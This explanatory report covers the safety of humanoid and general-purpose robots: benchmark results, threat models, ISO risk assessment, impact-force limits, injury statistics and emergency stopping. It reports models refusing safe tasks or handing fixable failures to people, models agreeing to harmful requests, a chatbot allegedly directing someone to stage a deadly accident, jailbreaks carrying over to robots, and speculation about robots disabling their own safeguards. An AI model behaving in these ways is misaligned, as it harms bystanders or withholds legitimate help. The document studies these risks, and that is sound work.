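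Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1 per cent on single images and 61.5 per cent on sequences. Most of its errors were overcautious. It never agreed to a harmful request, and it went straight ahead in fewer than 5 per cent of the cases that called for a different response. But it held back on 49.2 per cent of the image tasks it could safely have done straight away. RoboBrain 2.0-7B, a small model built specifically for robots, did far worse and agreed to 83.5 per cent of the harmful requests in the sequences.

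The models also had trouble deciding when to call for help. Claude Opus 5.5 handed 22.2 per cent of recoverable failures to a person. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made the opposite mistake and tried to recover by itself in 84.9 per cent of the cases that needed a person. Cui and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on 40,000 examples to improve its safety. Its overall score rose, but so did the share of recoverable failures it handed to a person, from 7.1 to 55.6 per cent. If a robot calls its owner about more than half of the failures it could fix itself, the owner may well stop answering.

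EmbodiSafety's scores are hard to apply to real robots for two reasons. The scenes come from an AI video generator and no robot carries out the answers, so the test cannot measure errors of grip or balance. The wording of the tasks also contains strong clues to the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3 per cent on the image tasks and 32.3 per cent on the same tasks without the images.

Robot companies now run such tests themselves. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. The benchmark covers how a model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google calls the planning model in that family its safest, citing gains in following safety instructions and on a benchmark of human proximity. Models have improved substantially since 2024, but even the best are not reliable enough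 to be a robot's only protection against semantic hazards.

### An AI that no longer needs a person's help

So far, the robot's task has been harmless. Some researchers worry more about an AI system with a harmful aim. A malicious user or a hacker might give it that aim, or its training might have given it goals that its developers didn't intend, a problem researchers call misalignment.

An AI system without a body has to get a person to carry out any physical action. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding paper of the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), illustrates this with a lawsuit over Google's chatbot Gemini. The chatbot allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage an accident that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. The man got tired of waiting for the truck and went home. PAISI argues that a capable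 robot controlled by the same model would have removed the need for him.

When a plan depends on a person to do the physical work, that person might refuse, which could stop the plan. This matters more on a large scale. Alt and colleagues note that a coup needs willing soldiers, and that robots could reduce the number of people who have to agree from thousands to a few. They also worry that a robot with access to its own hardware could remove its safety devices or, in the extreme case, build more robots.

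The evidence is strongest for misuse. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that commercial robots with language models inherit the models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, in which special prompts get round a model's restrictions. An attacker could use this to make a robot run into people or set off explosives. PAISI cites a test in which Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material for a user, although it refuses to reveal such material in text. Robots also tend to run their models on board for speed, which makes it easier for someone to hack or alter the model without the developer noticing.

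There is much less evidence that a robot would come to pursue a harmful aim without an attacker. Neither PAISI nor Alt and colleagues describe such a case. Both are recruiting for new organisations in the field, which gives them a reason to stress the danger but doesn't make their arguments wrong.

One objection is that today's robots are too unreliable to be much help to an AI system carrying out a harmful plan. PAISI acknowledges that frontier AI systems could currently get people to act more easily than they could control a robot. It reports that current robot models succeed at about 80 to 90 per cent of benchmark tasks in controlled conditions. If a plan has 20 steps, each as hard as one of these tasks, and any failure ends it, a robot with a 90 per cent success rate would complete the plan about 12 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, it would succeed about once in 90 attempts.

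Humanoids are also few and slow, they need regular charging, and a person can push one over or press its stop button. In 2025, the IEEE study group found no believable estimate of the size of the humanoid market. The forecast it considered the most conservative and best informed was $2 billion by 2032, which would buy 100,000 humanoids at $20,000 each, far too few to overpower a country.

These replies are convincing about a robot uprising but less so about a single attack, which might need only one robot in the right place. They also depend on robots staying as they are. Companies are spending billions of dollars to build more robots and make them more dexterous, and a robot that can change its own battery no longer depends on a person for power. Robots may also become harder to switch off once hospitals and warehouses can't function without them.

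For now, a person misusing a robot is a more realistic danger than a robot with its own harmful aim, and ordinary misjudgement is probably more common than either. Misalignment should become a more serious concern as robots get better at long tasks.

### Few or many joints, low or high autonomy

The effects of joints and autonomy are easiest to separate in machines that have many joints but little autonomy, or the reverse.

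| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Few powered motions** | Forklift with a driver: crushes someone or drops its load, usually through the driver's error | Fully automatic lift: shuts its doors on a hand or stops short of the floor. Self-driving car: also misjudges traffic |
| **Many powered motions** | Factory arm: strikes or traps someone. Remotely driven humanoid: also falls, kicks or spills hot oil | Humanoid with learned control: all of these, and also chooses the wrong thing to do with an object |

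A fully automatic lift has high autonomy by the usual definition, because it runs for years without an attendant and decides which floor to serve next. It can hurt people, and a software error could affect every lift of the same model. But it only moves one car up and down a closed shaft and opens and shuts some doors, so an engineer can list nearly everything that could go wrong, and a misread instruction just takes someone to the wrong floor.

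A remotely driven humanoid has the opposite profile. It can trap a finger, fall on a child or pour boiling water on someone. Its control software may decide where it steps, but the operator chooses the task and knows, or should know, that knives are dangerous around toddlers. Operators still make mistakes, as the one in Xiangyang did, but these are familiar mistakes that training, clear rules and keeping the audience farther away can reduce.

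A machine needs both many joints and high autonomy to choose and carry out a harmful action with an object. The lift cannot put a metal bowl in a microwave because it has no hands, and the humanoid would do so only if its operator decided to. A robot with both might store bleach in a drinks bottle or leave a toy on the stairs, and someone might be injured hours after the robot has left the room.

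A machine can make bad decisions even with few degrees of freedom. A self-driving car controls only its steering, drive and brakes, but it can still misjudge a situation on an open road. But Alt and colleagues point out that safety in driving centres on avoiding collisions, whereas most other physical tasks require contact. A household robot has to touch almost everything it works with, so its designer can't rely on a general rule against contact.

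The number of possible choices also grows very quickly. Suppose a household robot can do 200 things, such as pour, heat or hand over, with each of 500 objects. That makes 100,000 combinations. If the safety of each combination depends on which of 20 situations the robot is in, such as one with a child present, there are two million cases. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need more than seven months of nonstop work, and most of the cases would be harmless or absurd. The designer therefore has to leave many of these judgements to the robot.

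## Risk assessment and certification of industrial robots

Factory engineers avoid most of these judgements by deciding what a robot will do before assessing its safety. An arm that only moves castings from a machine to a conveyor never has to decide whether to hand someone a knife. Its designers can list the jobs people do around it, work out how each job could hurt someone, and add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable.

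Three ISO standards cover most of the risk assessment and certification of industrial robots. ISO 12100 describes how to assess the risks of any machine, ISO 13849-1 grades the parts of the control system that protect people, and ISO 10218 applies both standards to industrial robots.

### One robot cell, step by step

A cell is a robot arm together with the machines, fences and controls around it. Suppose a foundry wants an arm to take hot castings out of a die-casting machine, which forces molten metal into a steel mould, and put them on a conveyor. The integrator, the company that designs the cell, first writes down the cell's limits: which castings the arm will lift, how fast it will move, how long the cell should last and who will go near it. The limits also have to cover foreseeable misuse, such as an operator with a quota to meet climbing the fence to free a stuck casting.

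The integrator then looks for hazards task by task, because an arm endangers people in different ways during different tasks. In normal production, nobody needs to be near it. An operator freeing a stuck casting leans in beside an arm that has stopped but still has power. A technician teaching the arm new positions stands next to it while it moves. The closing mould and the hot metal would be hazards even without a robot.

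Next, the integrator rates each hazard. ISO 13849-1 offers a simple scheme with three two-way choices. The injury is either slight or serious, exposure is either rare or frequent (the usual dividing line is about once every 15 minutes), and the person either can or can hardly avoid the harm. The answers lead to a required performance level, from a to e, for whatever control function will protect the person. For the foundry, the ratings might look like this:

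| Task | What could happen | Severity | Exposure | Avoidable? | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every few minutes, an operator puts a steel insert in the gripper | The arm moves early and crushes the operator | Serious | Frequent | Hardly | e |
| A few times a shift, an operator frees a stuck casting | The arm restarts and crushes the operator | Serious | Rare | Hardly | d |
| Now and then, a technician teaches the slow-moving arm | The arm pins the technician | Serious | Rare | Yes | c |
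| All day, an operator lifts castings off a slow conveyor | A roller pinches a finger | Slight | Frequent | Yes | b |

Two careful engineers could disagree about whether a technician can dodge a slow arm, and that would change the required level from c to d. Some methods use finer scales. The severity scale in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* runs from a harmless startle through bruises and cuts to fractures. Finer grades make the result look more exact, but it still depends on someone's guess about how quickly a technician would react.

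ISO 12100 sets the order in which the integrator reduces the risks. The integrator first changes the design, for example by moving a sensor that needs weekly cleaning outside the fence so that nobody has to enter to clean it. The integrator then adds guards, such as the fence itself and a gate that stops the arm when it opens. Warnings and instructions come last, for the risk that remains. Design changes come first because they remove the hazard, whereas guards can break and operators can forget instructions.

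Each new protective measure can create another hazard. A fence can trap someone inside with the arm, for example, so the integrator repeats the risk assessment after adding one. Finally, the integrator validates the cell. This includes opening the gate while the arm runs at full speed, measuring how far the arm travels before it stops, and disconnecting wires to check whether the controls detect the fault.

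A certificate for a robot arm's built-in safety functions doesn't cover the cell where the arm is installed. In Europe, the integrator normally declares that the finished cell complies with the law, and for most machines no outside body has to check this.

### What a performance level measures

A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk. In the foundry, the gate switch, the electronics that read it and the relays that cut the motors' power form one safety function. A failure is dangerous if it lets the arm keep moving with the gate open. The performance level (PL) grades a safety function by how often it fails dangerously on average.

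| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made PL d the default for a robot's safety functions. At PL d, a cell running day and night would have a dangerous failure every few centuries, so 10,000 such cells would have between 9 and 88 a year. Most would injure nobody, because a person would also have to be in the robot's way before someone discovered the fault.

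A single ordinary switch or relay can't reach PL d. For example, a gate switch that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, reaches only PL b. Designers usually add a redundant switch with its own wiring, so that either switch can stop the arm.

Redundancy provides less protection if the first switch's failure goes undetected. In that case, the chance that both switches fail over a 20-year life is about 24 per cent, an average of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which only reaches PL c. The controller therefore compares the two switches every time the gate opens, and keeps the arm stopped if they disagree. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such checks detect. With 90 per cent coverage, the pair fails about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is well within PL d.

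This calculation assumes that the switches fail independently. Two switches from the same faulty batch, or two cables in the same duct, may fail together. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires measures against such shared failures, such as separating the cables or using two different types of switch. If one failure in fifty disabled both switches at once, the pair would still reach PL d.

A performance level (PL) measures only how reliably a safety function works, so the risk assessment has to establish that the function is the right one for the hazard. For example, a gate switch rated PL e, the highest level, does not protect an operator who climbs over the fence.

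### Why the whole application matters

In July 1984, a robot killed a 34-year-old die-cast operator in the United States by pinning him between its rear end and a "safety pole", a fixed post in the robot's work area. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that he had 15 years' experience and that many considered him among the most adept with the plant's two robots. In *Occupational Fatality*, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH, 1985) found that neither he nor his colleagues seemed to recognise the danger of the pole, and that the robot's safeguards were probably worse at preventing deliberate entry than accidental entry.

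That pinch point existed only once someone had put a pole behind the robot, so examining the robot alone could not have revealed it. The same arm can also be harmless with a foam gripper and lethal with a saw. ISO 10218 therefore has two parts. Part 1 covers the manufacturer's design of the robot, and Part 2 covers the integrator's design of the application, including the tool, workpiece, surrounding machines and people's tasks.

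ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025, replacing those of 2011. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new editions explicitly state requirements for functional safety (making safety functions work reliably and showing that they do) that the old ones often left implicit. They also sort robots into new classes, each with its own functional safety requirements and test methods, so a small, weak arm does not have to meet every rule for a large one.

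The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety, and incorporates earlier guidance on grippers and on loading parts by hand. The most important change for robots that work outside fences is the inclusion of TS 15066, the specification on people and robots working together. The Robot Report describes these as requirements for collaborative *applications*. The wording matters because makers have long sold "collaborative robots", a term that wrongly suggests a robot can be safe to work beside regardless of what it is holding.

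### Keeping a distance

One way to do without a fence is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down and then stops before anyone can reach it. The distance it has to keep is

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C + Z

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, while the system reacts (t_r) and the robot stops (t_s). The second is how far the robot moves, at speed v_r, while the system reacts, and the third, d_s, is how far the robot moves while braking. C allows for how far someone can reach into the zone before the sensor responds, and Z allows for errors in locating the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

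Suppose a robot arm moves at one metre per second, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and braking takes another 0.3 seconds and 15 cm. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 64 cm and the robot 25 cm. If the scanner is near the floor, it detects the person's legs but not an outstretched arm, so C, the allowance for reach, might be 1.1 metres. With 12 cm for measurement errors, the required separation is about 2.1 metres.

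Halving the arm's speed, with equally hard braking, reduces the distance only to 1.7 metres, because most of it comes from the person and the sensor. A better sensor might save more space than a slower robot. But no realistic sensor makes the distance short enough for people who need to work within arm's reach of the robot.

### Limiting the force of contact

The alternative, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch people but keeps the force of contact low. The designer needs to know how fast the arm can move without exceeding a given force on a given part of the body.

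TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has stored an energy of F²/2k. The energy available to compress it comes from the two bodies' motion towards each other, and equals ½μv², where v is their closing speed and μ is the reduced mass of the robot and the body part. At the moment of greatest compression, all of this energy is in the spring. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for speed gives

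v = F / √(μk)

For an adult's chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, a mass of 40 kg and a force limit of 280 newtons for a brief blow. An arm with 24 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg payload has an effective mass of 12 + 5 = 17 kg by the half-mass rule. The reduced mass of the arm and chest is 11.9 kg. The speed limit is the force limit divided by the square root of the stiffness times the reduced mass, which is 280/546, or about 0.5 metres per second.

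The result depends heavily on which part of the body the arm could hit. The same arm could hit a free 0.6 kg hand at 1.3 metres per second without exceeding the hand's limit, which is also 280 newtons. If the arm traps the chest against a wall, the limit for a sustained squeeze is only 140 newtons. The motors can keep pushing after the arm stops, so the integrator has to limit their force as well as the arm's speed.

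Pressure has its own limits, separate from those on force, so a narrow tool can exceed the pressure limit at a force that would be acceptable from a padded palm. At the breastbone, the limit for a brief blow is 240 newtons per square centimetre, so a blow of 280 newtons through a one-centimetre-square tip would exceed it.

The pressure limits come from tests in which 100 healthy adults reported when pressure began to hurt. They are cautious for factory use because pain normally starts well before injury. But they are a poor guide to how much pressure a household robot may put on a toddler, since no children were tested. The specification also treats contact with the face as something to prevent, which is easier at a workbench than in a room where a child is crawling.

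### Why the mass rule fails for a walking robot

The half-mass rule assumes that the robot's base stays still. When the base is bolted down, the links near it hardly move while those near the hand move fast, so counting half the total mass is a tolerable approximation. When a humanoid walks into someone, its trunk, legs and arms all move at walking speed, and if the trunk hits the person squarely, nearly all of the robot's mass can contribute to the impact.

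For Atlas, using the rule's mass of 45 kg gives a speed limit of 0.38 metres per second for hitting the chest of a person who is free to move. Using the robot's full 90 kg gives 0.34 metres per second. If a wall keeps the person from moving away, the limits drop to 0.26 and 0.19 metres per second. If Atlas walked into a person who was free to move at one metre per second, an unhurried pace, the force would be about 830 newtons using the full 90 kg, roughly three times the force limit.

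The rule is too strict for the hands. If a fingertip's effective mass is 3 kg, the hand could safely move at about one metre per second, nearly three times as fast as the rule allows.

The posture-dependent formula for effective mass can correct both errors. Falling is a worse problem. The chest limit of 280 newtons corresponds to 1.6 joules, but a 90 kg robot releases about 700 joules when its centre of mass drops by 80 cm. A person underneath wouldn't absorb all of that energy, but even a small share would far exceed the limit. Slowing the robot's joints doesn't prevent this, because the energy comes from gravity.

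### The injury record

The first robot-related death in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979, when an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker. The robot kept working, and no one found the body for 30 minutes. Layne (2023) describes this death in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, which identifies 41 deaths over those 26 years from the national census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them. In 32 cases, the robot struck or crushed someone while moving under its own power.

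Maintenance was under way in 24 of the 41 cases (59 per cent). In 12 of these, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These tasks bring people inside the fence, often in a hurry, with a machine that may restart as soon as the jam clears or the sensor works again. The operator who died in 1984 had neither shut off all power nor locked the switch, both of which Layne recommends during non-routine work so that nobody can turn the robot back on.

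Maintenance accounted for 42 per cent of the deaths in the first half of the period and 73 per cent in the second. Better guarding during normal production may explain some of the rise, but the census also allowed longer descriptions from 2011, so later records were more likely to mention maintenance. The total is probably too low, because the search found only deaths whose descriptions contained words such as "robot". Such deaths have continued since 2017. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, lists a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 in its *Accident Search Results*.

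*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in federal reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. A humanoid has arms and also walks, so it could plausibly cause both kinds of injury. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, over 95 per cent of them in manufacturing.

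Most robot injuries are relatively mild. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, examined 1,076 claims. In 85 per cent, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work. Cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Robots with fixed bases were involved in 87 per cent of the claims.

Annual claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards contributed. That is plausible, but the study does not adjust the number of claims for the number of robots or hours worked. Claims would have fallen even without the standards if factory work in Ohio had become safer in general or if fewer people had done it.

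The Ohio figures also include 202 claims, almost a fifth of the total, in which the robot had no power. Cutting the power removes a factory robot's most lethal hazards, but people can still strain their backs lifting its parts, or trip and hit their heads on its motionless arm.

These records contain little about humanoids, which manufacturers have only recently begun selling. They mostly cover simple machines, and the method for assessing their risks is mature. Much of the worst harm occurs outside normal production, when a person enters the robot's space to deal with a problem. A general-purpose robot will probably need such help often, and may have no fence to mark where its space begins.

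### The lawsuit against Figure AI

One dispute over a humanoid's impact forces has reached court. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in northern California on 21 November 2025. Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

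According to the complaint, Gruendel ran impact tests in July 2025 in which the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes these passages. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee beside it.

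Gruendel also alleges that when he arrived, Figure had no formal risk assessment process and no system for reporting incidents, and that two executives told him they disliked written product requirements. If true, this would have made the first step of ISO 12100 difficult, because a designer needs a written description of a machine's limits to assess it. He adds that the company dropped work on an emergency stop for the robots near its staff.

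A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

Even if the measurements are accurate, they show how hard the robot can hit but not how often it would hit someone. A factory arm can also break a skull, which is why it has a fence. But the figures would matter a great deal for a robot meant to work without a fence. In the spring model, force is proportional to speed, so reducing a blow from twenty times the pain threshold to the threshold itself would mean moving at a twentieth of the tested speed, which is slower than most customers would want.

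### What the method assumes

The procedure for the foundry cell works because its designers know the tasks, the arm follows a fixed program, the people near it are trained, and cutting the power makes the arm safe. All four assumptions can fail for a general-purpose robot.

An integrator can't fill in the table of hazards without knowing which tasks the robot will do. A robot that switches from emptying a dishwasher to trimming a hedge needs a new assessment, which the owner is unlikely to carry out. The maker could in principle approve a short list of tasks and block everything else, but the robot would then no longer be general-purpose.

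When a robot runs a fixed program, the integrator can watch every motion in advance and find the worst one. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues that AI rules this out because its behaviour is inherently random. Sharif founded the robot-safety company 3Laws and has a commercial interest in new methods. Randomness also does not fully explain the problem, since many learned policies always give the same output for exactly the same input. They are still hard to predict because a robot's cameras almost never deliver exactly the same input twice, and nobody can tell from inspecting the network what it will do with a new one. The integrator can still assume the worst motion the motors allow, but a strong robot would then have to be fenced off again.

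Whether the people near a robot are trained depends on where it works. In a factory, some jobs bring skilled staff close to a robot that has to stay switched on. An integrator quoted in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* says that work outside production requires "trained personnel familiar with the hazards unique to this mode". A warehouse can train its staff to work near a humanoid, but a family can't train a two-year-old or every visitor, and it won't have a maintenance technician there if a sock jams the robot's hand.

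An employer can restore these three conditions by giving a humanoid one fixed job behind a fence and letting only trained staff inside. Most of the established method then applies, because the robot is being used much like a factory arm. The fence doesn't restore the fourth condition for a technician who has to go in. Brakes hold a factory arm in place when it loses power, but a humanoid that balances on two legs may fall on the person who pressed the stop button.

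## Stopping safely when the robot must keep its balance

Whether a stop button makes people safer depends on the machine's safe state. This is the condition its controls put it in when something goes wrong, where it should not harm anyone.

A factory arm is in its safe state when it is switched off. The floor holds up its base, and springs clamp its brakes as soon as the current stops. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive, because it reaches and stays in its safe state without power. A cut cable or a blown fuse has the same effect as the stop button, so the designer doesn't have to foresee every fault.

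A humanoid on two feet must actively balance to stay in a safe state, so its sensors, computer and motors must keep working for as long as it stands. The fault that makes someone press the emergency stop button may be in one of those parts.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the motors' power.

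| Stop category | Motor power | Factory arm | Walking biped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Brakes clamp and the arm halts | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Slows down smoothly, then brakes clamp | Stops, then falls unless its final posture is stable without power |
| 2 | Stays on throughout | Motors hold the arm still | Stands for as long as its balance control works |

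A humanoid that stops and remains standing fits only stop category 2, which leaves the power on. But ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, which both end with the power off. Unless the standards committees change this rule, a biped has to reach a posture it can keep without power, such as sitting, before its emergency stop is complete.

Prather and Keller write that a humanoid is not necessarily safe when its power is off and all its joints are braked, and that engineers should assume a locked pose is unstable. Most shop-window mannequins need a stand to stay upright, even though their joints are locked too.

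### The energy of a fall

The average humanoid in the IEEE study group's data weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases

E = mgh = 66 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 520 joules

The floor and the robot's own frame would absorb much of this energy, and a glancing blow transfers less than a direct one. But even 1 per cent of it would be about three times the 1.6-joule limit for the chest.

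The speed of the impact depends on how the robot falls. If its knees fold, it slumps more or less on the spot. If it stays rigid and topples, the head of a robot 163 cm tall hits the floor at nearly 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

A robot can still injure someone after it falls by pinning them. A 66 kg robot weighs about 650 newtons, and the limit for a sustained squeezing force on the chest is 140 newtons. Someone pinned under the robot's trunk could bear much of its weight until help comes. Prather and Keller's group mentions toddlers and elderly people among those whom a collapsing robot could trap.

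### Why a walking robot can't just freeze

A robot stays upright without moving its feet only if its centre of mass is above the area its feet enclose and is not moving out of that area too fast. During a step, one foot is in the air and the body is moving forward, so a robot that froze then would tip over.

Roboticists work out where the next foot has to go with a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on a massless leg. To come to rest, the robot has to put its foot on the capture point, which lies ahead of the centre of mass by

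x = v √(z/g)

where v is the walking speed, z is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 90 cm above the floor and a speed of one metre per second, x is 30 cm. If the front of the standing foot reaches only 15 cm ahead of the centre of mass, the robot can't stop on that foot and has to finish its step. At half a metre per second, x is 15 cm, and the robot can just stop where it is.

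A stop command that arrives mid-step therefore takes longer to carry out than one that arrives when both feet are down. The extra step goes in the direction of travel, so it can also bring the robot closer to the person it is stopping for.

Braking too hard tips the robot over. The floor slows the robot by pushing back on its feet, while the body above them keeps going, like a standing passenger in a braking bus. The robot starts to tip over its toes when its deceleration exceeds g × d/z, where d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front of the foot and z is the height of the centre of mass. With the same values of 15 cm for d and 90 cm for z, the limit is 1.6 metres per second squared. A car on a dry road can brake about five times as hard, and a bolted-down arm has no such limit.

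### A certified cell around an uncertified robot

Engineers at Siemens tried to find out where the established safety method fails for a humanoid. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-by-1.5-metre cell in which a Unitree G1 walks between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closes off most of the cell. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guards the open side.

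When a person breaks a sensor beam or presses the stop button, a safety controller outside the robot sends a stop message over a wireless link. Software on the G1's computer receives the message and commands the walking controller to halt and stand. The link detects missing or damaged messages by numbering and checking each one, and the robot also stops if no valid message arrives within 192 milliseconds. It can't start again until an operator resets the system by hand.

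Ding and colleagues compared this chain with a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, which has published failure rates.

| Step | Ordinary emergency stop | Dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Stop button and its wiring | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | Light curtain and stop button; established methods apply |
| Decide | Safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller; established methods apply |
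| React | Two contactors (heavy-duty relays) cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless link, software on the robot and balancing policy; no figure |
| Whole chain | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure |

The ordinary emergency stop fails dangerously about once in 15,500 years on average, which easily meets the strictest performance level, PL e. The failure rates come from the reference design, and the team has not yet recalculated them for the parts in its own cell. But the first two steps should be about as reliable because they use the same kinds of certified equipment.

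The method fails at the third step. A contactor cannot perform this step, because cutting the power would make the robot fall. Unitree's walking controller has to do it instead, and nobody outside Unitree can readily inspect that controller or say how often it fails. The computer it runs on has no safety rating. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, and they do not claim that the whole system meets any performance level.

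A rough calculation shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose the cell runs 24 hours a day, and the robot makes one safety stop a day and falls in one stop out of a thousand. That gives 4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. However good the light curtain is, this rate meets only PL a, the weakest grade. To reach PL d, the usual grade for industrial robots, the robot would have to fall no more than once in about 42,000 stops.

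The trials so far are much too few to show this. The team cut communication with the robot in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable and stopping the safety controller. The G1 came to a stable stand in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still stay up in all 12 trials about 7 per cent of the time.

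Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials for each of eight situations, including people crossing the light curtain while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. They report stopping times for these situations but not how often the robot fell. They leave repeated restarts, false alarms and the relation between walking speed and stopping distance to a later study.

A failure rate per hour may also be the wrong measure for loss of balance. Prather and Keller's group argues that such rates suit parts that wear out or break at random, while a loss of balance depends on what the robot is doing and what is around it. A robot whose walking controller has no faults can still fall if someone shoves it hard enough, so engineers would also have to measure the controller's success rate in stated conditions.

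### How far away people have to stay

The stopping time determines how far the light curtain has to be from the robot. ISO 13855, the standard on the placement of protective devices, gives the distance as

S = KT + C

K is the usual walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, T is the time from detection to standstill, and C is again the allowance for reach. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm thick, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm.

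In the Siemens cell, the electronics and the wireless link take up to 0.12 seconds and the robot takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, so Ding and colleagues use a worst case of 1.1 seconds. The required distance is then 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 mm, about 1.9 metres, which is more than the width of the cell. An arm that stopped within 0.4 seconds of detection would need less than 0.8 metres.

Even 1.1 seconds is a little optimistic, because it assumes the wireless link works normally. If the link fails just as someone walks in, the robot may wait the full 192 milliseconds before it reacts. The total time then rises to about 1.27 seconds, which agrees with the slowest of the 12 trials, and the distance rises to nearly 2.2 metres.

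The formula also assumes a stationary hazard, but a humanoid may be walking towards the person. Suppose the robot walks at one metre per second, continues at that speed for 0.12 seconds and then slows steadily for a second.

| What uses up the distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Person walks for 1.1 seconds | 1.76 |
| Hand passes through the curtain | 0.13 |
| Robot walks on, then slows to a stop | 0.62 |
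| **Total if the robot stays up** | **2.51** |
| Robot, 1.32 metres tall, topples towards the person | 1.32 |
| **Total if it falls** | **3.83** |

A faster robot needs more room. An early version of Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit could walk at 1.5 metres per second, according to New Equipment Digest's *Digit*. At that speed, it would need another 31 cm. Ding and colleagues keep the problem manageable by restricting where the G1 walks and how fast.

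The allowance for a fall follows an example from Prather and Keller's group: a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in the direction it is moving. The group doesn't propose this as a rule. In a warehouse aisle three metres wide, such a zone would leave no room for anyone to pass.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

Stopping may be riskier at some times than at others, and it would help to know when. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate, from moment to moment, the chance that a G1 could still stop safely. Three of the Siemens engineers were also on this team.

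The researchers first defined a stop as a separate controller bringing the robot to a standing posture with both feet on the ground. They then sampled thousands of moments from a task in which the robot picks an object off a conveyor cart, carries it away and puts it down. From each moment, they simulated the stop and recorded whether the robot reached the standing posture without falling, hitting anything or bending a joint too far. They trained the network to predict the result. Taking more samples from the parts of the task where the network's predictions were poor gave nearly the same accuracy with about 40 per cent less data.

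Most failed stops happened while the robot was picking and placing objects, not while it was walking. Its legs were still, but its arms hit something on their way to the standing posture because the stopping controller had no information about the objects around it. A designer who worried only about falls could miss this risk. It also means that the network had few examples of stops in mid-step to learn from.

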